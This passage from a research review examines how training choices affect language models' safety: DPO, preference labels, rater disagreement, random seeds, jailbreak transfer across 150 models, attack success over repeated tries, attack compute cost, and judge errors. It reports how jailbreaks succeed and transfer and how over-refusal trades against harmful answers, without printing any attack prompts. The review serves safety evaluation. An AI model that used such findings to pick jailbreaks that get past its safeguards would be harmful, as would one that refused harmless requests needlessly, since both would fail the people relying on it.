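| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The language model filter made almost no difference to the three small models, which supports the view that the damaging examples don't look unsafe. In the 8-billion-parameter model, random removal produced 2.0 points of the 4.7-point improvement, so choosing which examples to remove accounts for a little over half of it.

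It is less clear what the filter removed, though it took out more mathematics examples with program errors, more simple coding tasks and more short exchanges, such as a greeting and its reply. The researchers raise the possibility that direct answers teach a general habit of immediate compliance. A direct test would be to remove one of these types at a time and retrain the model.

The filter also removed about 40% of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, Tülu 3's two main collections of safety data, including some refusals. An example's similarity to unsafe responses may therefore partly reflect a shared subject rather than a shared effect on behavior. All the safety tests involved attacks, so they didn't measure whether losing these examples made the models more willing to fulfil plain harmful requests.

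### The same data on different models

The same safety data can work well on one model and poorly on another. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that had already received SFT on the same set of general conversations. They used the PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons for DPO, treating the safer response as preferred. On 500 harmful instructions, the Mistral model gave safe responses 45.2% of the time and the Llama model 78.3%.

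The researchers did not list safety rates from before DPO, so some of the 33-point gap may have existed already. But the gap nearly closed when they cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Safety rates rose to 82.1% for Mistral and 87.3% for Llama. DPO adds up the changes in probability over all the tokens in a response, so it can reduce its loss by lowering the probability of later tokens in a long unsafe answer. Shortening that answer puts more weight on its opening, where a model normally either refuses or starts to comply.

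In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran a similar experiment and included the missing scores from before training. They started with three assistants that other developers had modified to stop refusing requests, and trained them with DPO on the same safety comparisons. The table gives the rate of harmful responses, averaged over three tests (AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI) and three training runs.

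| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 88.7% | 73.9% |
| DPO, random order | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% |
| DPO, easy to hard | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| DPO, growing pool | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% |
| DPO, growing pool with three reference models | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Llama began with a slightly higher rate than Qwen but ended 16 points lower after ordinary DPO, so their starting rates can't explain why they responded differently to the same examples. Developers should retest a dataset that makes one model safe before relying on it for another.

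### The order of examples

The remaining rows of the table show the effect of presenting the same examples in a different order. To estimate how difficult an example was, Kumar and colleagues had the untrained model answer its prompt. They counted the example as easy if the model's answer was closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one.

Ordering the same training examples from easy to hard reduced harmful responses by 3 to 6 points, with the loss and number of training steps unchanged. The improvement is clearest for Llama. Qwen's results varied so much between runs that its 3.7-point improvement could be due to chance.

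The growing-pool method draws examples at random from a pool that starts with easy ones and gradually adds harder ones. It halved Qwen's rate but did slightly worse than the simple order for Llama. It also shows the model easy examples more often, so its effect isn't due to order alone. The full method, in the last row, splits the data into three levels of difficulty and resets the reference model after each level. Each reset also lets the model move further from where it started, because DPO then measures change from the new reference.

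The full method did best on every test, with over-refusal near zero on XSTest, and reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. A developer could therefore get a large improvement from the same comparisons, but only the smaller gains in the easy-to-hard row are evidence about the effect of order alone.

### What "preferred" means in a dataset

A preference label marks one of two responses as better, but that response can still be harmful. Before training, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to classify both responses in each pair from two widely used datasets as safe or unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it labelled 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe. In the single-turn part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it labelled 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe. Of nearly 93,000 pairs in total, only about one in eight had a safe preferred response and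 an unsafe rejected one.

These labels are not necessarily mistakes. Anthropic's workers compared many of the responses for helpfulness, so the losing response may be safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred response only has to be safer than the alternative. If a developer uses such pairs to teach refusal, DPO can raise the probability of a harmful answer because the alternative was worse, even though the training data look like safety data.

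Written guidelines have a similar influence, as InstructGPT's helpfulness-first instructions showed. For Tülu 3's preference data, Ai2 asked GPT-4o to rate responses on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but not on harmlessness. That omission may help explain why DPO weakened Tülu 3's refusals, since a full answer to a harmful request can score well on all four criteria.

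### Who the raters are

People often rate the same response differently, even when given the same definitions. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. Each response had about three raters, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases.

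That figure counts even a one-point difference as disagreement, so it exaggerates the conflict. A better measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each demographic group in the study, so people in the same group also disagreed a lot.

Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black raters scored them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white raters did. Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models on feedback from different groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on white raters' feedback than on Black raters'.

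The way the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity, on the same scale.

| Method | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Part of the effect could come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating gives the model more examples, while requiring unanimity leaves only about 15% of the responses. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one rating per response, which favors their explanation. Reducing the scale from five points to two also weakened the effect, from 0.242 to 0.198.

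Recruiting a different group of raters may therefore change the tone of a model's answers about gender less than handling the same ratings differently. The choice of raters might have a larger or smaller effect on whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

### When a language model gives the feedback

Replacing people with a language model, as in Constitutional AI, removes some of this variation. Ai2 had five language models judge the same 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses, then trained a model on each set of judgments with DPO. The resulting models' average safety scores ranged from 61.6 to 62.8. The choice of judge hardly mattered, but all five followed the same criteria, which did not include harmlessness. Safety scores would probably have varied more if the criteria had differed.

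Language models' judgments can also match one another but differ from people's. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small open reward model trained partly on Anthropic's comparisons. Before training on those comparisons, the model scored harmless text 0.85 lower than comparable harmful text. Afterwards, it scored harmless text 2.09 higher. Even so, in 26% of the pairs, it gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected.

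GPT-4 Turbo tended to agree with the reward model. It matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after this training, but in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked wrongly both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of this to ambiguous or noisy human labels, which is plausible given how often raters disagree. But two language models can also share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that the human labels were wrong.

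*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides evidence of such biases. The researchers rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature, such as length or formatting, and kept the rest as similar as possible. Reward models and language model judges preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. For vague language and jargon, their preferences were miscalibrated in more than half of cases. The researchers looked for the source of these biases in the reward models' training data. Because language model judges also showed these biases, replacing human raters with a language model may make the labels more consistent without making them more accurate.

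### Reward models trained on the same preferences

Two reward models trained on identical comparisons can still reward different values, because each keeps some tendencies of the language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by scoring every token in a model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

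Among ten leading reward models, those built from Llama ranked words about freedom, success and ability higher than those built from Gemma did. The Gemma models favored words about love, family and friendship. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers included five from this second group and none from the first, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama models.

These reward models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from small Llama and Gemma assistants, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even with that many, a Qwen reward model still differed from the other two.

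The result shows that a preference dataset doesn't fully determine a reward model, although it comes from one-word answers about values, which are very different from refusals of harmful requests. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such differences between reward models, as well as differences in the size of the rewards. In the earlier example with β = 1 and a reference model that refuses 10% of the time, a reward gap of 2 led to 45% refusals. A reward model with a gap of 0.2 would rank every pair just as accurately but lead to only 12%.

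In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), researchers trained the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models and compared the results against a known true reward. The more accurate reward models did not always produce better language models. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale, so the result wasn't simply due to some reward models producing larger numbers.

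*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar test on Tülu 3 8B. Researchers took the SFT checkpoint, which averaged 54.1 on their tasks, and trained it with PPO using reward models that differed in starting model, data and settings. The best result beat Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint, which averaged 60.3. The reward model's starting model had the largest effect. Reward models with high benchmark scores often failed to improve the language model if the two had different starting models, and changing the KL penalty did not fix this. A developer who switches to a higher-ranked reward model therefore has to retrain and test the assistant to see whether it improved.

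## How much of the difference is chance, and how much comes from pretraining?

If a developer runs the same post-training twice on the same base model, the resulting assistants can differ by several percentage points in how often they refuse harmful requests. If the developer also repeats the pretraining on identical data, the new model tends to be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Most comparisons of training pipelines test only one model from each, so they can't separate this variation between runs from an effect of the method.

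Much of this chance comes from the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In post-training, the seed mainly sets the order of the examples. In pretraining, it also sets the model's random starting weights.

### Repeating the same post-training

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the random seed affects safety when a developer fine-tunes an existing model. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They tested the models after each of five passes through the data. Their harmfulness score is the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils.

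After four passes through Dolly, Llama scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. That is a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests between models with the same training data and settings. This was the widest spread among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, so it is not typical. Some of it may come from the test, because the researchers describe this case while discussing responses sampled partly at random, which can give the same model different scores on repeated tests. But sampling alone would typically spread five scores over less than 0.05, so the training seed probably contributed.

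Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every combination and with every seed. Sampling responses with more randomness had a smaller and less certain effect. It made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team with only one training run might have concluded the opposite.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested the effect of chance in DPO alone. They ran DPO from one SFT checkpoint built on OLMo 2 1B with three seeds, which changed only the order of the preference pairs. The resulting models refused between 29.7% and 37.3% of the harmless prompts in an over-refusal test. When they repeated one run with the same seed, refusal rates on seven sets of prompts changed by at most 1.6 percentage points, so most of the spread came from the order of the pairs.

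### An experiment with 150 models

The DPO test was a preliminary check for a much larger experiment on pretraining. Chang and colleagues used DataDecide, a collection of base models from Ai2 that includes three 1-billion-parameter models for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models for each dataset were trained on the same 100 billion tokens and differ only in pretraining seed.

The researchers gave each of these 75 base models the same post-training twice, with different seeds. The post-training was SFT on Tülu 3's data, including its safety examples, followed by DPO. They then sent the 150 resulting models 3,212 harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks and sampled 20 responses to each. The WildGuard classifier again identified the refusals.

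Each model therefore has a non-refusal rate for every prompt. The correlation between two models' rates shows whether the same jailbreaks work on both. It ignores the overall level, so two models can have a correlation of 1 even if one model's rate is 10 percentage points higher on every prompt.

With only 20 responses per prompt, each rate is a noisy estimate, which lowers the correlation even between identical models. The researchers corrected for this with a formula from 1904:

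corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

Here r is the measured correlation between models A and B, and ρ is each model's reliability, meaning how strongly its rates would correlate with those from a fresh set of 20 responses. To estimate ρ, the researchers correlated the rates from a model's odd-numbered responses with those from its even-numbered ones, then adjusted the result because each half has only 10 responses. For example, two models with a measured correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of 0.945 each have a corrected correlation of 0.984.

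### Same data, different weaknesses

The table shows the average results. The middle column shows what share of the jailbreaks that worked at least nine times in ten on one model did so on the other. The last column shows how often two attack templates whose success rates differed by 10 to 20 points on one model ranked in the opposite order on the other.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Dependable jailbreaks that carry over | Template order reversed |
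|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data and run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Changing only the post-training seed left the pattern of weaknesses almost intact. A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. This contradicted Chang and colleagues' prediction that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

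A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and the strongest jailbreaks transfer well. The tenth of prompts that worked most often on one model worked 93% as often on another model from a different run on the same data. Part of this agreement arises because some templates work well on almost all models and some requests are easy for almost all models to refuse. On the 1,212 prompts built from templates, the researchers subtracted the average effect of each template and each request. The correlation then stayed at 0.946 for models from the same run but dropped to 0.421 for models from different runs on the same data.

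These differences matter to anyone looking for a model's worst weakness. The most successful of 91 templates was the same in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. The pattern of non-refusal rates is also distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run. Using these rates alone, the researchers matched each of the 75 models with one post-training seed to its counterpart from the same pretraining run with the other seed. With 50 random prompts, they still found the right match 98% of the time.

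To look for the cause, they computed each model's refusal direction, as Nguyen and colleagues did in their comparison of objectives. For each prompt, they changed one model's internal activity along this direction to match that of a model from another pretraining run. The first model's non-refusal rates moved about halfway toward the other model's. Models from different runs therefore seem to vary partly in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal, and partly in something this direction doesn't capture.

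Pretraining data had a small effect here, but the effect may be larger for more unusual datasets. All 25 datasets are general-purpose collections made largely of web text. The outlier keeps only the top 3% of documents according to a classifier of educational quality. Models trained on it had an average correlation of just 0.647 with models trained on the other datasets, and the effect of using this dataset was nearly as large as that of the run.

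### How often jailbreaks succeed

Pretraining data had more influence on how often jailbreaks worked than on which ones worked. When the researchers averaged each model's non-refusal rate over all the jailbreaks, the data accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%.

The 95% intervals are wide: 12% to 70% for the data, 16% to 59% for the run and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed. The results therefore don't establish that the data matter more than the run. The shares also depend on the prompts and the judge, as the next table shows.

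| Prompts and judge | Pretraining data | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, WildGuard | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Jailbreaks, Qwen3Guard | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Plain harmful requests, WildGuard | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Harmless requests, WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

On harmless requests, we have better evidence that the run mattered more than the data, because their intervals don't overlap. Two teams that pretrained on identical data and followed the same post-training pipeline could differ noticeably in over-refusal.

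These are all shares of a fairly small total. For jailbreaks, the standard deviation in the non-refusal rate was 3.5 points between datasets, 2.7 between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Sampling added only 0.15 points, so drawing more responses from the same models would have barely reduced the uncertainty.

### Why the same seed doesn't give the same model

Pretraining runs can differ in their effects even when they share a seed. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. After post-training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, which is much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on this dataset than to the 0.985 for models that share a run.

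The runs diverged because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the order slightly changes the rounding. In a short test, the weights of identical runs differed by a few parts in a million after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. At the end of a full run of 69,369 steps, the distance between the repeated model's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the original's and those of a model with a different seed. The repeated model's final loss and its average score on ten standard benchmarks were within the normal range for the dataset, so the usual tests of a base model would not have shown that its weaknesses had changed.

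The researchers also trained two models that shared only the starting weights with one released model and only the data order with another. Sharing either one made no detectable difference to the correlation, which was 0.822 for models that shared just one and 0.823 for models that shared neither.

Post-training was far more repeatable than pretraining. When the researchers repeated it from the same base model with the same seed, the corrected correlation was 0.9999, even though they changed how the work was divided among processors. This is probably because post-training is short and starts from a model that already has most of its behavior, while pretraining starts from random weights and gives small differences much more time to grow.

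### Different safety data matter more than the run

Every model in the main experiment learned to refuse from Tülu 3's safety examples, so the researchers repeated SFT on a few of the base models with the same number of safety examples from other public collections. They kept the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Among these new models, sharing a pretraining run still raised the correlation by 0.178, about as much as before.

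But the correlation between models with the same base and different safety data was 0.558, well below the 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs with the same safety data. For the main dataset, the average non-refusal rate on jailbreaks also fell from 49% to 25%. Chang and colleagues therefore limit their main conclusion to models with the same post-training.

This is the study's most useful result for comparing pipelines. One change to the SFT data moved the average rate by 24 points, while the differences due to chance were a few points. The result is also consistent with the large effect of training examples in Ai2's experiments. However, much of the drop in correlation may be specific to one test. The correlation was 0.390 on prompts from WildJailbreak, whose training examples were in the old safety data but not in the new, compared with 0.821 on the template prompts.

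The study used only small models, one family of pretraining runs and one pipeline without a reinforcement learning stage. Sharing a pretraining run also mattered at 150 and 300 million parameters, but nobody has tested whether it matters as much in models the size of a commercial assistant. That test would need several complete pretraining runs, and a single run at 7 billion parameters can take about 15,000 hours of processor time. WildGuard also missed many refusals, but the researchers' own labels for four of the models showed the same pattern.

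### Refusal erosion

Pretraining can also affect safety in a way that doesn't show until a later stage. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, which had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier training. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of them. All six then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on general preference data.

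The researchers measured refusal erosion, the drop in a model's refusal rate during a training stage after SFT:

refusal erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after the later stage

A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests after SFT and 60% after DPO has an erosion of 30 percentage points. Measuring the drop distinguishes a model that keeps refusing harmful requests after DPO from one that only started with a higher refusal rate.

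After SFT, the copy trained on web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy trained on safety text refused 88.2%. They also scored within about a point of each other on general ability and instruction following, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer either. DPO then lowered the first copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points, to about 57%, and the second's by 24.0 points, to about 64%. The next table gives the erosion on each test in percentage points, averaged over three seeds, and includes a copy that went straight to SFT without extra text.

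| Test | No extra text | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

About two-thirds of the average difference between web text and safety text comes from XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe prompts. But the difference is in the same direction on all three tests and varies little between seeds.

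The protection from the safety text largely disappeared when a model was then trained on another 500 million tokens of web text. Erosion on XSTest was 50.7 points in that order, compared with 34.8 when the web text came first. The content of the safety text also mattered, and not only because it supplied refusals to copy. Text about norms and the proper conduct of AI contained more explicit refusals but gave little protection.

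The same difference appeared with reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues trained the two main copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a reward only for correct answers and a KL penalty. Both learned the task equally well, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy. This supports the earlier explanation for the loss of refusals in Tülu 3, because training on arithmetic alone weakened refusals considerably despite the KL penalty.

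The protection did not clearly improve safety. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests after DPO, and classifier scores showed at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the two copies' responses.

The effect also faded when the extra text was a smaller share of pretraining. The same 500 million tokens reduced erosion by about 9 points when added after 49 billion tokens, by 3 points after 504 billion and by about half a point after 4 trillion. The 3-point reduction varied so much between seeds that the true effect could be zero. One percent of 4 trillion tokens would be 40 billion tokens of safety text, which the researchers did not test.

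Chance could also explain some of this difference. Lu and colleagues repeated SFT and DPO with three seeds but did not repeat the training on the extra text, so each copy comes from a single run of that stage. But they found the same pattern in Pythia, a different family of models, which makes a chance result much less likely. Average erosion in Pythia was 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text.

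### Comparing a gap with repeats

A difference between two pipelines is hard to interpret without knowing how much repeated runs of one pipeline differ. In the 150-model experiment, post-training seeds alone produced a standard deviation of 2.1 points in the average non-refusal rate. The difference between two models trained from the same base with identical pipelines would then have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and roughly one pair in 20 would differ by more than 6 points. If the models also came from separate pretraining runs, one pair in 20 would differ by more than 9 or 10 points.

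Chance variation on this scale can easily reverse a ranking. When Chang and colleagues compared two pretraining datasets using one model from each, the resulting ranking contradicted the ranking by the average of all six models per dataset 23.4% of the time. For pairs of datasets whose averages differed by at least 2 points, this still happened 14.8% of the time.

By this standard, the 30-point gap between Tülu 3 and Hermes 3 is far too large to be chance. The gap between OLMo 3's Think and Instruct models, 3.7 points on one test and 5.6 on the other, could more easily be chance. Its confidence intervals exclude zero, but they describe how the result might change with different prompts, so they are good evidence that these two checkpoints differ and much weaker evidence that Ai2 would get the same difference if it trained both models again. The same caution applies to reasoning models, where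 reinforcement learning beat SFT on the same prompts by 0.02 to 0.07.

These numbers can't serve as a universal margin of error. By WildGuard's count, about half of the jailbreaks worked on the 1-billion-parameter models, so their rates could vary widely in either direction. A model with an unsafe rate of 4% probably varies by fewer percentage points, though perhaps by a larger fraction of its rate. Researchers therefore need to repeat the pipelines they are comparing and score every run on the same test.

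Repeating a pipeline on one base model, even with consistent results, also can't show that it is safer in general, because it may preserve refusals less well on another base model. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the same DPO stage weakened refusals much more in one model than in another, though the two had looked equally safe beforehand.

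## What should be scored when two pipelines are compared?

A safety score can be consistent across repeated runs and still mislead. For example, a model that refuses everything has a low unsafe rate even though it is no help to users. Each common score has a similar weakness, so a comparison needs several scores, chosen so that a model can't do well on all of them by being evasive or incapable.

### Refusal and over-refusal

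The unsafe rate on plain harmful requests is how often an assistant responds unsafely when someone asks for harmful help without disguising the request. It is easy to measure, but many finished assistants now score close to zero, so it does little to distinguish them. On a test with 200 unsafe prompts, a gap of one percentage point is two prompts. Other benchmarks have the same problem. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were close together.

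Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure. In the 150-model study, Chang and colleagues counted every coherent response that wasn't a refusal as a failure, including harmless replies to harmful requests. Other teams count only responses that give harmful help, and some include instructions that wouldn't work. Under that rule, a weak model that writes a useless recipe scores as badly as a capable model that writes a working one.

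A comparison of two pipelines should report over-refusal alongside the unsafe rate. The table shows four invented models. The last column is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones.

| Model | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal | Difference in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Refuses half of all requests at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
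| Cautious | 5% | 20% | 75 points |
| Permissive | 15% | 5% | 80 points |

The model that refuses everything has the best unsafe rate, but it tells harmful requests from harmless ones no better than chance. The difference in the last column shows this, but it isn't enough to choose between the cautious and the permissive model. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. The cautious model gives 5 harmful answers and refuses 1,980 harmless requests, while the permissive model gives 15 and refuses 495. The cautious model therefore refuses about 150 more harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. That could be a good trade if the harmful answers would help someone with a weapon, but a bad one if they would be rude jokes.

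This calculation overstates how often users will meet a refusal, because over-refusal tests consist of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and few ordinary requests are like that. The rate on such a test is still useful for comparing models.

### Attack success and the number of tries

A model's responses to plain requests are a poor guide to how it will respond to a determined user. Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles and found that Qwen2.5 1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of the originals but 91.5% of those in the most effective style. Because the higher figure is the worst result from 20 styles, it doesn't estimate how often the model fulfills harmful requests in normal use. Some styles also encode the request, and a model that can't decode it will look safe without having refused anything.

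The attack success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. The next table shows three invented models that each fulfil 10% of disguised requests on a single try.

| How the 10% is spread over requests | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request works 10% of the time | 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| The chance varies between requests | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| One request in ten always works, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |

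With one try the models look equally safe, and with 100 tries they could hardly differ more. In the middle row, the chance of success follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If its parameters are a and b, the success rate within N tries is

1 − [b / (a + b)] × [(b + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + N − 1) / (a + b + N − 1)]

With a = 1 and b = 9, this simplifies to N / (N + 9). *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes SABER, a method that fits such a distribution to a few tries and predicts the result of many more, for example 1,000 tries from 100 samples. Its developers consider success over many tries a more accurate measure of risk than success on one.

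The same thing happens with real models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to 100 harmful prompts at different settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. The average success rate on one try hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success on individual prompts became much more varied. Two teams using different sampling settings could therefore find similar success rates for a model on one try but different rates on many.

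### What an attack costs

Ten tries of one attack can take far more computing than ten tries of another. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose two measures that account for this. Let R(n) be the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within n tries. Let C(n) be the average number of arithmetic operations spent per request within those n tries, given that the attack stops when it succeeds.

- The cost to 50% success is the smallest C(n) for which R(n) is at least 0.5. It is infinite if the attack never gets that far within the allowed number of tries.
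- Average efficiency is the area under the curve of R against C, divided by the total computing spent. It is meant to show how much risk an attacker gains per unit of computing.

The printed formula for the second definition gives the average height of the curve, a plain number between 0 and 1, but the results are in risk per trillion operations. They seem to include a second division by the amount of computing.

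The table shows the published values for attacks on HarmBench requests. Compute is in trillions of operations, and efficiency is in thousandths of risk per trillion operations.

| Model and attack | Success within ten tries | Cost to 50% success | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B base, templates | 100% | 9.2 | 53.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B base, gradient search | 100% | 59.3 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, templates | 86% | 21.2 | 22.1 |
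| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, templates | 83% | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Both attacks always break the Tülu 3 base model, but gradient search requires over six times the budget of the other attack to reach a 50% success rate. Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version have nearly the same success rate after ten tries, but the attacker is 28% less efficient against the safety-trained version. The full curves also show that, under iterative rewriting, the safety-trained model was easier to break at small budgets and harder at large ones, so either model could look safer depending on the budget chosen.

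The compute needed for an attack is a less suitable measure when the models differ in size. Gradient search took about 20 times as much compute on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion version. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, and each pass through it takes proportionally more operations, so most of the increase comes from size and little from better refusals. Two pipelines with the same base model don't have this problem, though a model that writes longer responses will still take more compute to attack. The measure also leaves out human effort, such as the time someone spent writing a template that anyone can now copy.

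### When judge error cancels

All of these rates depend on the judge, and automatic judges often disagree. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared several on the same responses and found their verdicts only moderately correlated. In the OLMo 3 audit, the Instruct model had an unsafe rate of 3.9% under one judge and 24.1% under another.

Chang and colleagues measured the errors of their judge, WildGuard, by hand-labelling 400 responses from the 150 models without seeing its verdicts. Almost all the errors overstated compliance. WildGuard correctly labelled 97.7% of the responses that complied, but it also labelled about 37% of the other responses, mostly refusals, as compliance. It had put the average non-refusal rate on jailbreaks at 52.8%. After correction for these errors, the rate was 27.8%, with a 95% interval of 23.0% to 32.4%.

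An error this large can still leave a comparison intact. Let p be the true rate of compliance, s the share of compliant responses that the judge catches, and f the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

If s and f are the same for two models, the first f cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, so the measured gap is (s − f) times the true gap. With the audit's values, a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 6 points, and the ranking would be right.

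The error doesn't cancel if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose both models truly comply 30% of the time, but f is 0.37 for a model that refuses indirectly and 0.20 for one that refuses bluntly. The measured rates are then 55% and 43%, a gap of 12 points between equally safe models.

The reverse may have happened in the 150-model study. WildGuard gave two of the models the same non-refusal rate, 49.3%, but by human labels the rates were 26.7% and 33.9%. By these figures, f was about 0.32 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. With fewer than 300 responses per model, chance could explain some of this difference. But these two models had the same kind of post-training, and models from different pipelines probably differ more in how they phrase a refusal.

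The usual correction multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "complied" verdicts that people confirm. Chang and colleagues used one precision for each source of prompts, which is reasonable for an average over many models. It would not work for comparing two models, because models with the same measured rate would still have the same rate after correction. Each model needs its own precision estimate, based on human labels of its own responses.

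Human labels are imperfect too. When two researchers labelled the same 1,200 responses, one marked 322 as harmless compliance and the other only 114, and they settled their differences by discussion. A second automatic judge can show where human review is most useful. In an earlier audit, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were right 91% to 95% of the time when they agreed, but WildGuard was right only about 40% of the time when they disagreed.

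*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared four published judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under five attacks, and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. This overstates their error in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals. The more important result for comparing pipelines is that accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject, so the judges' errors don't cancel out in the comparison.

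Schwinn and colleagues also found that attacks which sample many responses benefit from the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses as harmful, an attack that samples 100 responses and keeps any that are flagged will seem to succeed on 63% of requests, even against a model that never gives harmful help. A judge that is good enough for scoring single responses may therefore be useless for measuring success over many tries.

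Using the same judge for training and testing creates a similar bias. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B to be safer and reduced its unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, but the same Claude model supplied both the training rewards and the test labels. Some of the improvement could be specific to that model's scoring. If a pipeline used a judge in training, a different judge should score it in testing.

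### Missing answers and visible reasoning

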